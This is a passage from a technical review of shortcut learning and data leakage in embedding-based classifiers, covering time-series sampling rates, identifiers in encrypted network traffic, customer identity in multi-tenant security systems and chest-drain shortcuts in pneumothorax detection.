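For signals that change within the hour, Graf and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the states. For one layer, two step sizes Δ and Δ′ and a signal of length *T*, the difference is at most

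(‖*B*‖*M*/α)(1 − *e*<sup>−α*T*</sup>) max(Δ, Δ′).

Here *M* is the signal's fastest rate of change, α is the state's slowest decay rate and ‖*B*‖ is how strongly readings enter the state. The limit is proportional to the longer of the two steps. Coarse sampling of a fast signal can still produce quite different states.

The decoder needs its own adjustment, because similar states alone do not determine the spacing of the forecast values. It uses the encoder's output as the coefficients of a set of smooth curves, sums the curves and evaluates the result at whatever interval the user wants. FlowState can thus produce quarter-hourly forecasts from hourly data.

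In tests on electricity transformer data, the design produced similar embeddings for the same period at hourly and quarter-hourly rates. The similarity disappeared when the hourly data no longer matched the period. The researchers also thinned the data to intervals from 15 to 135 minutes and compared FlowState with three other forecasting models. FlowState had the lowest error at most intervals. Its lead was largest at unusual intervals, and some of the other models caught up only at common ones such as 30 or 60 minutes, which were probably in their training data. On a broad benchmark, a small FlowState trained without the rate adjustment had an error of 0.799, compared with 0.725 for the standard version.

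The adjustment depends on someone supplying the right scale factor. Graf and colleagues divide 24 by the number of steps in the series' main cycle, which gives 0.25 for data recorded every 15 minutes with a daily rhythm. They call this a simple heuristic and list it as a limitation. The same factor also applies to the whole series, so it cannot represent irregular intervals between blood tests.

### The missing test of reliance

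A head can rely on the sampling rate even when embeddings at different rates are similar. If it gives a large weight to a small remaining difference, accuracy can fall even though the embeddings barely change. Conversely, in the EEG comparison by Steglich and colleagues, the encoder whose embeddings changed most lost little accuracy. Graf and colleagues measured similarity and forecast error, but did not train a probe to predict the sampling rate or a classifier that could exploit it.

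None of these studies of time-series encoders made the sampling rate correlate with a label and then reversed the correlation. This experiment would be fairly easy to set up, because researchers can downsample each high-rate recording to several lower rates, much as Mussabayeva and colleagues converted EEG recordings to three references. Their comparison of an exposed head with a control head would then show how much a head relies on the sampling rate.

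Thinning a recording to half its sampling rate also halves the number of readings, unless the recording is twice as long. An encoder may respond to this difference in count or duration instead of the sampling interval. An auditor would need to run the test twice, once with equal durations and once with equal numbers of readings. Interpolating the missing readings would not solve the problem, because the smooth stretches between real values would themselves be a trace of preprocessing.

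The experiment is harder to interpret for hospital records. An auditor can delete blood tests from a record but cannot add ones that nobody ordered. Deleting tests at random also breaks the link between the number of tests and how concerned the doctors were, so a fall in accuracy could mean either that the head had relied on hospital routine or that it had lost useful results. Comparing the effect of deleting tests that repeat an unchanged value with the effect of deleting informative ones would help distinguish these explanations.

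## Encrypted network traffic: connection and address identifiers

Network operators sort traffic by application or website, for example to prioritise video calls or find malware. Encryption hides the content of the packets, so a classifier can use only what remains readable. Researchers have trained encoders on raw packets and reported accuracies of up to 98%. Much of that accuracy came from recognising connections whose other packets were in the training data, as the sepsis classifiers did with patients.

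### What remains readable

A packet has headers, which are used to deliver it, and a payload, which carries the application's data. The IP header contains the sender's and receiver's addresses. The TCP header contains a port number for the program at each end, a sequence number that counts the bytes sent, an acknowledgement number that counts the bytes received, and often timestamps. Packets that share two addresses, two ports and a transport protocol form a connection.

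TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts the payload but not these headers. The length of each encrypted record also stays visible, as does part of the handshake, in which the two sides agree on how to encrypt. The client's first message may name the requested website in plain text. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a review of traffic classifiers, points out that datasets often take their labels from this name, so a classifier that receives the name as input can get the label directly from it.

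### How a random split gives away the label

Many of these classifiers label single packets. If a developer divides the packets at random, which is a packet-level split, most connections end up in both the training and the test data. The leak then works as follows:

1. When a connection opens, each side picks a random starting point among about 4.3 billion sequence numbers and counts upwards from there. A side that sends one megabyte uses only about 0.02% of the range.
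2. The random split puts 80% of the connection's packets in the training data, where the model sees numbers just above 3,100,000,000 labelled as website A.
3. A test packet from the same connection has the number 3,100,400,000. The model finds the nearest numbers it has seen and answers "A".

The next visit to website A starts from a new random number, so none of this helps in real use. But for almost every test packet, the training data contains another packet from the same connection. Even in a connection of five packets, the chance that none of the other four is in the training data is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%.

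Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, describe the sequence and acknowledgement numbers as an implicit connection identifier of about 64 bits. TCP timestamps also help identify the connection, because packets sent close together have similar values. The remedy is a group-held-out split by connection, which keeps all packets of a connection on the same side.

### Six encoders tested again

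Zhao and colleagues re-tested five published encoders. ET-BERT, TrafficFormer and netFound adapt a language model to packets, while YaTC and NetMamba arrange packets in rows like an image. They also tested their own encoder, Pcap-Encoder, which they trained to reconstruct packets and then to answer questions about the headers, such as what the destination address is.

The hardest task was to identify which of 120 websites a packet belonged to. The data came from CSTNET-TLS1.3, which leaves out the start of each connection, including the message that can contain the website's name. The table shows accuracy in percent. An unfrozen encoder continues training along with the head.

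| Encoder | Packet-level split, unfrozen | Connection-level split, unfrozen | Packet-level split, frozen | Connection-level split, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 85.7 | 71.0 |

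The split may not explain the whole drop. For the connection-level tests, but not the packet-level ones, Zhao and colleagues also cut every training class down to the size of the smallest.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the identifiers better. Zhao and colleagues replaced the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets with random values. The ET-BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%, so it had relied heavily on these fields. A new classifier, trained and tested with the fields randomised, reached 52.2%. It had found other cues, some of which probably still identified the connection, because its accuracy was well above the 28.0% from the connection-level split.

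Classifying whole connections is easier than classifying single packets. With the first packets of each connection as input and a connection-level split, the unfrozen YaTC and NetMamba reached 77.3% and 78.3%, and netFound, which uses more packets, reached 90.8%. Their frozen versions scored between 16.9% and 34.0%.

### Why the frozen test says more about the embedding

When the encoder is frozen, the head can use only what pretraining put into the embedding. Training the encoder on labelled examples changes the embedding, so pretraining may contribute nothing to a good score. Zhao and colleagues showed this by replacing ET-BERT's pretrained weights with random ones before training it on the website task. It still reached 97.1% with the packet-level split.

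In the original ET-BERT embeddings, 71% of packets had no packet from the same website among their five nearest neighbours. After unfrozen training with the packet-level split, 97% of packets came from the same website as all five of their nearest neighbours.

The packet-level split can inflate scores even when the encoder is frozen. Pcap-Encoder's frozen score was about 15 points higher with this split, and TrafficFormer's almost 24 points higher. Their embeddings probably contained connection identifiers that the head could use, although the different training sets may account for part of the gap. A poor frozen score is also inconclusive, because another kind of head might do better.

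### Addresses remain useful after a clean split

Splitting the data by connection prevents a model from using sequence numbers as identifiers, but the model can still use addresses. Two visits to a website are separate connections, and both may go to the same server. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model can identify the website from the server's address.

A fair measure of this must count rare websites as much as popular ones, as macro-F1 does. For each class, precision is the share of connections assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of connections in the class that the classifier finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes. Suppose 90 of 100 connections go to website A and 10 to website B, and a classifier always answers "A". Its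 accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for A and 0 for B, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

By this measure, much of Pcap-Encoder's success on the 120 websites came from addresses. When Zhao and colleagues removed the addresses from both the training and test data, Pcap-Encoder's macro-F1 fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. Simple classifiers trained on header fields also lost about half their score. The best of them, LightGBM, a set of decision trees, fell from 82.4% to 40.6%, still far better than Pcap-Encoder.

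In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on encoders that classify whole connections. They split the CSTNET data by connection and left the encoders unfrozen. Hiding the source and destination identifiers lowered ET-BERT's macro-F1 from 85.23% to 60.04% and YaTC's from 92.92% to 74.42%.

They also found that many combinations of addresses, ports and protocol occurred with only one application. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because a client usually picks a new port for each connection, so most combinations would be unique even if the addresses were unrelated to the application.

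An address may be the best available clue in a company network where each service has a fixed server. It becomes unreliable when websites share servers or change addresses, or when the classifier moves to another network. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends deciding case by case whether to remove such fields, rather than removing them everywhere.

### Hiding one field at a time

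Packet headers have named fields in known positions, so an auditor can find an identifier and hide it before the encoder processes it, a method called field occlusion. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 field occlusion experiments on ET-BERT and YaTC. They overwrote chosen fields with random or constant values, retrained the classifier and measured the change in accuracy. Each task had ten websites, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.10.

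Hiding the addresses and ports had the largest effect, reducing average accuracy from 0.96 to 0.51 for ET-BERT and from 0.90 to 0.62 for YaTC. These averages cover 12 ways of cutting traffic into examples on two datasets, and ET-BERT's individual results ranged from 0.08 to 0.97.

After hiding addresses and ports, Wickramasinghe and colleagues randomised other fields in the setups where one connection could supply several examples. Randomising the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, the packet's identification number and checksum lowered average accuracy by a further 0.06 for ET-BERT and 0.05 for YaTC. Randomising the timestamps and the window size (how much data the receiver will accept) had about the same effect.

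Small losses like these can mislead an auditor who hides one group of fields at a time, because another group may carry the same information. ET-BERT's accuracy on single CSTNET packets was 0.97 with addresses and ports hidden. Hiding the first group of fields lowered accuracy by 0.01 and hiding the second lowered it by 0.03, but hiding both lowered it by 0.14.

A classifier retrained without a field can learn to use a substitute, so its loss in performance shows how well the task can be done without that field, not how much the original classifier relied on it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the existing classifier dropped to 19.5%, while the retrained one reached 52.2%. Randomising a field only at test time measures reliance more directly, but it also gives the model combinations of values that did not occur in training.

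Occlusion also showed that ET-BERT and YaTC were not relying on patterns in ciphertext. Some developers had suggested that encoders find such patterns because encryption is imperfectly random. Given only encrypted payloads, ET-BERT scored 0.12 and YaTC 0.30. Replacing every encrypted byte with a random one left both scores the same, and replacing every byte with the same constant raised YaTC's to 0.39. YaTC had evidently been using the length of the payload, and the encrypted bytes added only noise.

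Earlier reports of such patterns may have come from unencrypted traffic. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016, a widely used dataset, were not encrypted.

The experiments covered only two encoders and ten websites at a time. Information about a hidden field can also remain in other fields. The checksum in an IPv4 header is calculated from all the other header fields, including both addresses, so the sum of the numbers that make up the addresses can be worked out from the original checksum if the other fields stay visible. Liu and colleagues' simple classifiers, for example, received the checksum but not the addresses. Whether a classifier can exploit this is uncertain, but an auditor can easily avoid the problem by hiding the checksum too.

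### Measuring the link between fields and labels

Wang and colleagues' method, BiasSeeker, looks for suspicious fields without training a classifier. It calculates the mutual information between a field *X* and the label *Y*, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log<sub>2</sub> [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))]

Fields with many different values get high scores by accident. Take four packets, two from each of two websites, and a field with a different value in every packet. Each value occurs with only one website, so *I* is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common labels. But it would also be 1 bit if somebody shuffled the labels. BiasSeeker therefore uses adjusted mutual information,

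AMI = (*I* − E[*I*]) / (max{*H*(*X*), *H*(*Y*)} − E[*I*]),

where E[*I*] is the average after shuffling and *H* is the uncertainty of a variable in bits. For the field with four different values, AMI is (1 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0. For a field with one value per website, *I* and both uncertainties are 1 bit and E[*I*] is ⅓, so AMI is 1.

Across 19 public datasets for recognising applications, malware and VPN traffic, addresses and ports were consistently among the highest-ranked fields. Other results depended on the task. Replacing absolute timestamps and sequence numbers with relative ones lowered AMI most for malware and least for VPN traffic, so the absolute values were a greater risk in the malware data.

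Wang and colleagues hid high-ranking fields from NetMamba and from a decision tree on six datasets to check whether those fields mattered to a classifier. Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy in all 24 comparisons, but by very different amounts. Setting them to zero lowered NetMamba's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on 18 CSTNET websites and by 10.3 points on ransomware. Hiding the website name raised accuracy in 8 of the 24 comparisons, although Wang and colleagues report consistent losses.

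A high AMI is only a reason to examine a field more closely. Packet length may differ between a video service and a chat program because the services behave differently. AMI can also be high when the difference is an accident of data collection, so people still have to judge each field.

Wang and colleagues help with that judgement by comparing a field's distribution under different network conditions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence between a fast, stable network and a slow one that lost packets was 2.36 for the window size but only 0.05 for the packet length, so the window size evidently reflects the network more than the application.

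A low AMI does not show that a field is harmless either, because the method examines fields one at a time, and two fields can reveal the label together even if neither does alone. Neither AMI nor occlusion directly shows what an embedding contains. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) examined four traffic encoders more directly and found that their embeddings depended on the payload and responded inconsistently to changes in the input features.

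### What pretraining achieves without addresses and ports

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier encoders did badly partly because their pretraining tasks were poorly chosen. ET-BERT splits the bytes *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* into the overlapping pairs *ab*, *bc* and *cd*. When pretraining hides *bc*, *b* and *c* still appear in the neighbouring pairs, so the encoder can copy them and learn little about traffic. YaTC hides large patches and mostly fills them with average values.

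Their replacement, ByteBERT, predicts single bytes. A second encoder, TrafficDCNet, predicts the next byte and learns how to group bytes. A third, AlignTraffic, combines the other two and learns to match their embeddings of the same traffic. The table shows macro-F1 in percent for whole connections, with addresses and ports hidden and a connection-level split. ISCX-Direct is a collection of application traffic from which Liu and colleagues removed the unencrypted connections.

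| Encoder | CSTNET, frozen | CSTNET, unfrozen | ISCX-Direct, frozen | ISCX-Direct, unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 11.5 | 60.0 | 3.8 | 56.9 |
| YaTC | 35.8 | 74.4 | 55.1 | 61.3 |
| NetMamba | 11.8 | 77.1 | 24.5 | 65.6 |
| ByteBERT | 48.9 | 86.2 | 62.6 | 77.4 |
| TrafficDCNet | 58.8 | 86.0 | 63.7 | 67.7 |
| AlignTraffic | 64.2 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 83.9 |

The best simple classifier on header and handshake fields scored 58.5% on CSTNET and 69.1% on ISCX-Direct. The unfrozen AlignTraffic beat it by 30.7 and 14.8 points. The frozen version led by 5.7 points on CSTNET, although its accuracy there was lower than the simple classifier's (67.1% against 78.1%), and it trailed by 4.0 points on ISCX-Direct. Pretraining has clearly improved, but much of AlignTraffic's lead still depends on fine-tuning the encoder.

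Most of the useful information was in the readable handshake. Shuffling the payload bytes of the first packet in each CSTNET connection lowered AlignTraffic's accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, while shuffling those of the other four packets lowered it only to 89.0%. Most single CSTNET packets contain no handshake, which explains why AlignTraffic's macro-F1 on them was only 25.0%, against 63.7% for simple classifiers. On traffic from Tor, which wraps connections in further layers of encryption, no method exceeded 26%.

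*ProtoTab* (Huang, Li and Yang, 2026) removed more information, including the whole payload, the addresses, the temporary ports, the absolute sequence numbers, the TCP timestamps and the window size. That left 23 columns, including the time between packets. On CipherSpectrum, a recent collection of website traffic, simple decision trees given these columns reached a macro-F1 of 71.2%, while the best encoder given the same information as raw bytes reached 62.6%.

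ProtoTab, an encoder that keeps the columns separate, reached 89.3% on CipherSpectrum and 83.8% on the 120 CSTNET websites. It kept most of its lead over the byte encoders when Huang and colleagues skipped pretraining, so the arrangement of the input mattered more than pretraining. Putting the random session fields back into the input and the pretraining task lowered the frozen-encoder score on CipherSpectrum by 38 points, which shows that identifiers can make an embedding worse as well as make a test too easy.

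A classifier can still fail when the network changes, even if identifiers are hidden from it. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, recorded 120 visits to each of 195 websites with a traditional TLS key exchange and another 120 with a newer one designed to resist quantum computers. The newer exchange increases the server's part of the key data from 32 to 1,120 bytes, which changes packet sizes and positions. Classifiers trained on the traditional traffic lost much of their accuracy on the new traffic, with ET-BERT falling from 0.93 to 0.63 and YaTC from 1.00 to 0.36. When trained on the new traffic instead, both did as well on it as they had on the old. The websites were therefore still recognisable, but the original classifiers had learned cues tied to the traditional key exchange. Testing them only on traffic that used that exchange could not have revealed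 this.

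## Shared services: the customer behind the data

Companies that sell security monitoring, purchasing software or cloud storage usually run one system for many customers, or tenants, and may train one model on all the tenants' records. A tenant's identity affects many fields at once, so it is harder for an auditor to hide than an address in network traffic, which has a known position in the packet.

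A customer can still be recognisable after its name is deleted from the records. Each organisation names its computers and accounts in its own way. Its software versions and log formats may be rare among customers, and its staff's login times reflect its time zone and working hours. The mix of events also differs between customers. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the program that ranks security incidents in Microsoft Defender. The customers it serves use different security products, write some of their own detection rules and keep records of varying quality. If only one customer has a certain rule, any alert from that rule identifies the customer.

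Recognising the tenant becomes a shortcut when incidents are more common at some customers than at others. A head can then give every alert from a frequently attacked customer a high score without learning to tell real attacks from false alarms. Recognising the device became a shortcut in the same way when one device had recorded most of the ill patients.

Customers may also label similar events differently. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, describe a system that predicts whether a customer's analysts will grade an incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive". The analysts had no standard definition of a benign positive, and 81.1% of the system's errors in one region involved that grade. A head that recognises the customer can learn how that customer's analysts use the grade,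 which reveals little about the incident itself.

The mix of events can provide another shortcut. *STRAL* (2026) examines network alerts with 781 signature identifiers, each of which occurred with only one label, so a head could memorise the label for each identifier. But memorising would not have helped with almost half of the positive alerts in the test stream, because 7,658 of the 16,077 had identifiers absent from the training data. A new customer with its own detection rules could likewise produce identifiers that the head had never seen.

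### Known customers and new ones

Freitas and Gharib deliberately give their system the customer's identity so that its models can learn each security team's habits. They give each organisation, detection rule and product its own column, then compress the tens of thousands of columns into an embedding of about 40 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Including the customer's identity is legitimate here because the system serves customers whose past grades it already has.

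The researchers balanced the training and test data by grade but did not separate them by organisation. The average macro-F1 of 0.87 therefore describes performance for existing customers and may be too high for a new one. Freitas and Gharib also found that the system's suggestions of similar past incidents tended to be worse for small organisations with little history.

A probe for the organisation would be informative even here. The compression best preserves columns that vary a lot, and a column that is zero for all but a few incidents varies very little. The 40 numbers may therefore identify large customers better than small ones.

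Another design keeps what is specific to a customer separate from what all customers share. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Anomaly Detection for Multi-Tenant Cloud Platforms with Personalized Modeling*, combine shared model weights *w* with weights *w*<sub>i</sub> trained on one tenant's data:

*w*′<sub>i</sub> = *w* + α(*w*<sub>i</sub> − *w*)

With α = 0, every tenant gets the shared model, and with α = 1, each gets its own. A new tenant has no *w*<sub>i</sub> yet and would have to start with the shared model. The study reports an F1 of 93.4%, but its tenants were simulated and none was held out, so this figure does not measure how well the shared model would work for a new tenant.

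The right test depends on which customers the model will serve. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts how long lines of code survive. Its concordance, a ranking score similar to AUROC, was 0.83 with a split by file and 0.72 when the model was tested on later data. A split by repository gave the lowest scores, but that test measured how well the model transfers to unfamiliar projects. Similarly, a service for existing customers needs a test on their later records, and if it will take on new customers, it also needs a test on customers absent from training.

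### Two organisations with different alert software

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, a November 2026 study, Ghifiardi and Rachman moved two detectors from one real organisation to another. They trained the detectors on events from an Indonesian telecommunications company and tested them on 74,909 of its later alerts, each with an analyst's verdict. The first detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags alerts as unusual if few splits are needed to separate them from the rest. The second, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild harmless alerts, then flags any alert it rebuilds badly.

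Ghifiardi and Rachman then applied both detectors, without retraining, to 237,783 events from an Indonesian government health agency. The isolation forest's AUROC fell from 0.713 to 0.468, and the autoencoder's from 0.768 to 0.473. (Another table in the study gives the autoencoder's original score as 0.715.) Threats made up 61.4% of the 33,289 events the isolation forest ranked highest and 63.0% of the same number ranked highest by the autoencoder, compared with 66.4% of events picked at random.

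Both detectors used seven hand-made features. The agency had different alert software, IBM's QRadar, so the researchers replaced some features with rough equivalents. They compared the two organisations' feature values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of each organisation's alerts that fall below the threshold. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

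| Feature at the telecommunications company | Equivalent at the health agency | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Alert category | severity rating | 0.348 |
| Direction of traffic | credibility rating | 0.998 |
| Source computer recorded | same | 0.122 |
| Destination computer recorded | target recorded | 0.629 |
| Login event | missing from the export | 0.343 |
| Hour of day, sine | same | 0.082 |
| Hour of day, cosine | same | 0.114 |

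With a KS of 0.998, a single threshold identifies the organisation with (1 + 0.998)/2 = 99.9% accuracy if both organisations are weighted equally. The tenant can therefore be decoded from the features, but this is because the agency's traffic-direction column contained a credibility rating. The hour of the day hardly distinguished the two organisations.

The study shows that the detectors failed to transfer, but not that they relied on tenant identity. Like a head trained on ECGs from a single site, they were trained on data from only one source, so they could not learn that shortcut. The loss of one useful feature might explain the whole drop in AUROC. When Ghifiardi and Rachman removed the alert category from the telecommunications company's own data, AUROC fell to 0.407 for the isolation forest and 0.432 for the autoencoder, lower than after the transfer.

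The organisation and the alert software also changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Retraining the detectors on the agency's data would show whether the substitute features can support good detection. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend doing this once the organisations have agreed on common definitions for the features.

The study included a 128-dimensional embedding from a frozen encoder, but only a third method, trained by reinforcement learning, used it in the main comparison. The researchers did not transfer that method to the agency or train a probe to identify the tenant. When they gave the embedding to the two detectors at the telecommunications company, both scored close to chance (0.510 and 0.504).

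### Recognising machines by their sound

An older study of factory machines gives more direct evidence about embeddings. *Distributed collaborative anomalous sound detection by embedding sharing* (Dohi and Kawaguchi, 2024) simulated clients that each owned one machine and wanted to detect faults without sharing recordings. Each client sent embeddings from a frozen encoder to a server, which trained a network to identify which machine each embedding came from. Each client then used that network to measure how far a new sound was from its machine's normal sounds.

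There were three or four machines of each type, so guessing would identify 25% to 33% of them.

| Encoder | Numbers per time step | Machine identified correctly | Fault-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAMNet | 1,024 | 77.8% | 0.761 |
| PANNs | 2,048 | 80.8% | 0.762 |
| OpenL3, small | 512 | 77.5% | 0.837 |
| OpenL3, large | 6,144 | 97.0% | 0.862 |

The best method trained only on each client's own recordings had an average AUROC of 0.794. Both OpenL3 versions did better, so learning to tell machines apart appears to have helped with finding faults. Some of the gain may have come from the pretrained encoder, which the local methods lacked. On toy conveyors, however, the large OpenL3 version scored 0.702, compared with 0.747 for the best local method.

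PANNs identified machines slightly better than the small OpenL3 but was much worse at detecting faults, so decodability again did not reliably predict usefulness. Because each client had only one machine, the results don't show whether the network recognised the machine or its surroundings.

### Tests on unfamiliar organisations

There is very little published evidence on tenants, and there seems to be no study that trains a probe to identify real customers from embeddings of their records and then tests whether a head relies on that information. Much of the data is confidential. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) found only one existing alert dataset that met its requirements, and its authors are not allowed to share the company data they added.

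The best test on held-out organisations is in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019), which used hand-made features to detect phishing emails sent from hijacked employee accounts. The researchers trained their detector on emails from 52 organisations and tested it on later emails from the same 52 and another 40. It found 87.3% of known attacks overall and 91.0% of those at the 40 new organisations, with almost the same precision (23.3% and 23.1%).

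All 92 organisations used Office 365, so the email software was the same across organisations. The two most important features, the popularity of the linked website and the number of recipients, also mean the same thing at every organisation. However, the researchers retrained the detector each month on data from earlier months, apparently including data from the 40 additional organisations. If so, those organisations were new to the detector only in the first of the four test months.

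Two other studies hold out something similar to a tenant. *A Bring-Your-Own-Model Approach for ML-Driven Storage Placement in Warehouse-Scale Computers* (2025) left one large user of a shared storage system out of the training data and achieved similar savings on that user's jobs. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) left out one country at a time in a test of money-laundering detection and reported a modest drop in performance on the omitted country. Neither result shows how a head trained on embeddings from many customers would perform.

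Research on system logs often tests transfer between public datasets from different computer systems. *FusionLog* (2025), for example, reports F1 scores above 90% on three systems without labels from the target system. As in the alert study, changing the system also changes the software and its vocabulary.

### An audit for tenants

An audit could combine a tenant-only baseline, scores within each tenant and a test on held-out tenants.

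The tenant-only baseline gives every record its tenant's incident rate in the training data. On the combined test data from the telecommunications company and the health agency, a score that always ranked the agency's records higher would have an AUROC of about 0.565. This is ½ + β/2, where β is the difference between the agency's share of the threats (80.9%) and its share of the harmless events (67.9%). A model that scored 0.60 on the combined data would therefore be only slightly better than a score based on the tenant alone.

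Incident rates also change over time. The agency's threat rate fell from 80.5% in November 2025 to 55.5% in January 2026, a bigger difference than the one between the two organisations (66.4% and 49.7%). An auditor should therefore compute the baseline from earlier data and test it on later data, as with the head.

Scoring within each tenant, as the liver study did within each scanner, gives the tenant-only baseline a score of exactly 0.5. Freitas and colleagues use this approach to evaluate the ranking program in Microsoft Defender. They score each organisation's list of incidents separately and average the results over 1,000 organisations, weighting each equally. On average, 92.8% of the program's top ten incidents matched the experts' choices, compared with 9.5% for a random order.

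The individual results behind such an average are also worth checking. In the phishing study, 44 of the 92 organisations had no false alarms in four months, while three had more than 60% of the total. A head can do well on average within known tenants by learning separate rules for each, but those rules would not help a new customer.

In leave-one-tenant-out testing, the auditor trains a head on all tenants except one, tests it on the missing tenant, and repeats this for each tenant. The auditor also trains a second head on the same number of records, including earlier ones from the missing tenant, and tests it on the same data. The difference in performance shows how much familiarity with the customer helps. This is a real benefit if the service will have earlier records from the customer, but for a new customer it is the amount by which an ordinary test overstates performance.

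The held-out tenant must also be absent from the encoder's training data, because the encoder could learn that customer's vocabulary even from unlabelled records. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests this kind of exposure by varying which systems' log messages are available when the embeddings are built, while keeping the classifier and embedding size fixed.

Some overlap between customers is legitimate, because different organisations buy the same products and run the same software. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) measured how often descriptions recur in public purchasing records. Even when each supplier's records were kept entirely in either the training or the test data, 45.0% of the test descriptions in one collection and 41.9% in another also appeared in the training data. In an ordinary random split of the first collection, the best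 simple classifier was 56.0% accurate on descriptions it had seen and 31.9% accurate on new ones. Reporting accuracy separately for seen and new descriptions shows how much a new customer's result depends on familiar items.

An auditor can test whether the head relied on a tenant shortcut by running Mussabayeva and colleagues' reversal test with tenants in place of ECG devices. A lower score on missing tenants does not prove that it did.

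Researchers could try most of this on GUIDE, a public dataset that Freitas and Gharib released with their 2024 study. It contains a million security incidents from 6,100 organisations, with grades from the customers' own analysts. Freitas and colleagues have since added expert priority rankings for 499 of the organisations and assigned each organisation to a single split. GUIDE covers only two weeks in one region, so researchers could not use it to test how well a head performs when a customer's incident rate changes over several months.

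## Chest X-rays: treatment traces and the limits of erasing them

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a drain, to let the air out. An X-ray taken afterward may still show the pneumothorax, but it also shows the tube, which is post-event information for a head that should detect the condition.

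Holding out a hospital or a scanner would not reveal this shortcut. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so a head that relies on them can do well on new patients and at new sites. It fails on untreated patients, who most need detection. If treatment times are recorded, a developer can use timestamps to drop images taken after treatment.

### Detectors that miss untreated patients

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a pneumothorax detector whose errors were reviewed by a radiologist, who noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The detector's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly measured how well the detector found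 cases that were already being treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found a way to expose the problem without drain labels. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the similarity of the detector's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. A radiologist comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate the known subgroups.

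Later studies support the finding. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested the detector CheXNet on pneumothoraces grouped by size. CheXNet did poorly on untreated cases of every size and notably better as the share of patients with chest drains rose. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that when a drain was present, detectors were consistently more confident of a pneumothorax, whether or not the patient had one.

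Heads trained on frozen encoders can use the same shortcut. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, trained linear heads on embeddings from eight encoders. Tubes were present in 74% of their images with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without, so a head that detected only tubes would have an AUROC of about 0.81. The actual heads reached 0.870 to 0.964, so they evidently detected more than tubes. However, an analysis of small pneumothoraces with and without tubes led the researchers to conclude that the heads did use the shortcut.

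*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap. A head on the frozen MedCLIP encoder had an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. The study apparently ranked patients with drains only against each other. A drain cannot help to rank patients who all have one, so the small gap does not rule out reliance on drains.

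### A shortcut and a secret

A November 2026 study by He and colleagues treats the tube as private information. In its scenario, a hospital shares embeddings so that others can train heads to detect pneumothorax. A tube reveals that a patient has had an invasive treatment, which the recipients do not need to know.

The trace of the tube is a shortcut only if a head relies on it, and in that case it harms untreated patients. It breaches privacy if somebody can decode the tube's presence from the embedding, even if no head uses it.

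They also differ over the correlation between tube and diagnosis. Anyone allowed to know that a patient has a pneumothorax can guess that the patient probably has a tube, so He and colleagues do not count that guess as a leak. But someone who needs a detector for untreated patients has no reason to accept a head that infers pneumothorax from a tube.

### How LEACE works

The standard method of linear erasure is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). For a variable with two values, it gives both groups the same average embedding.

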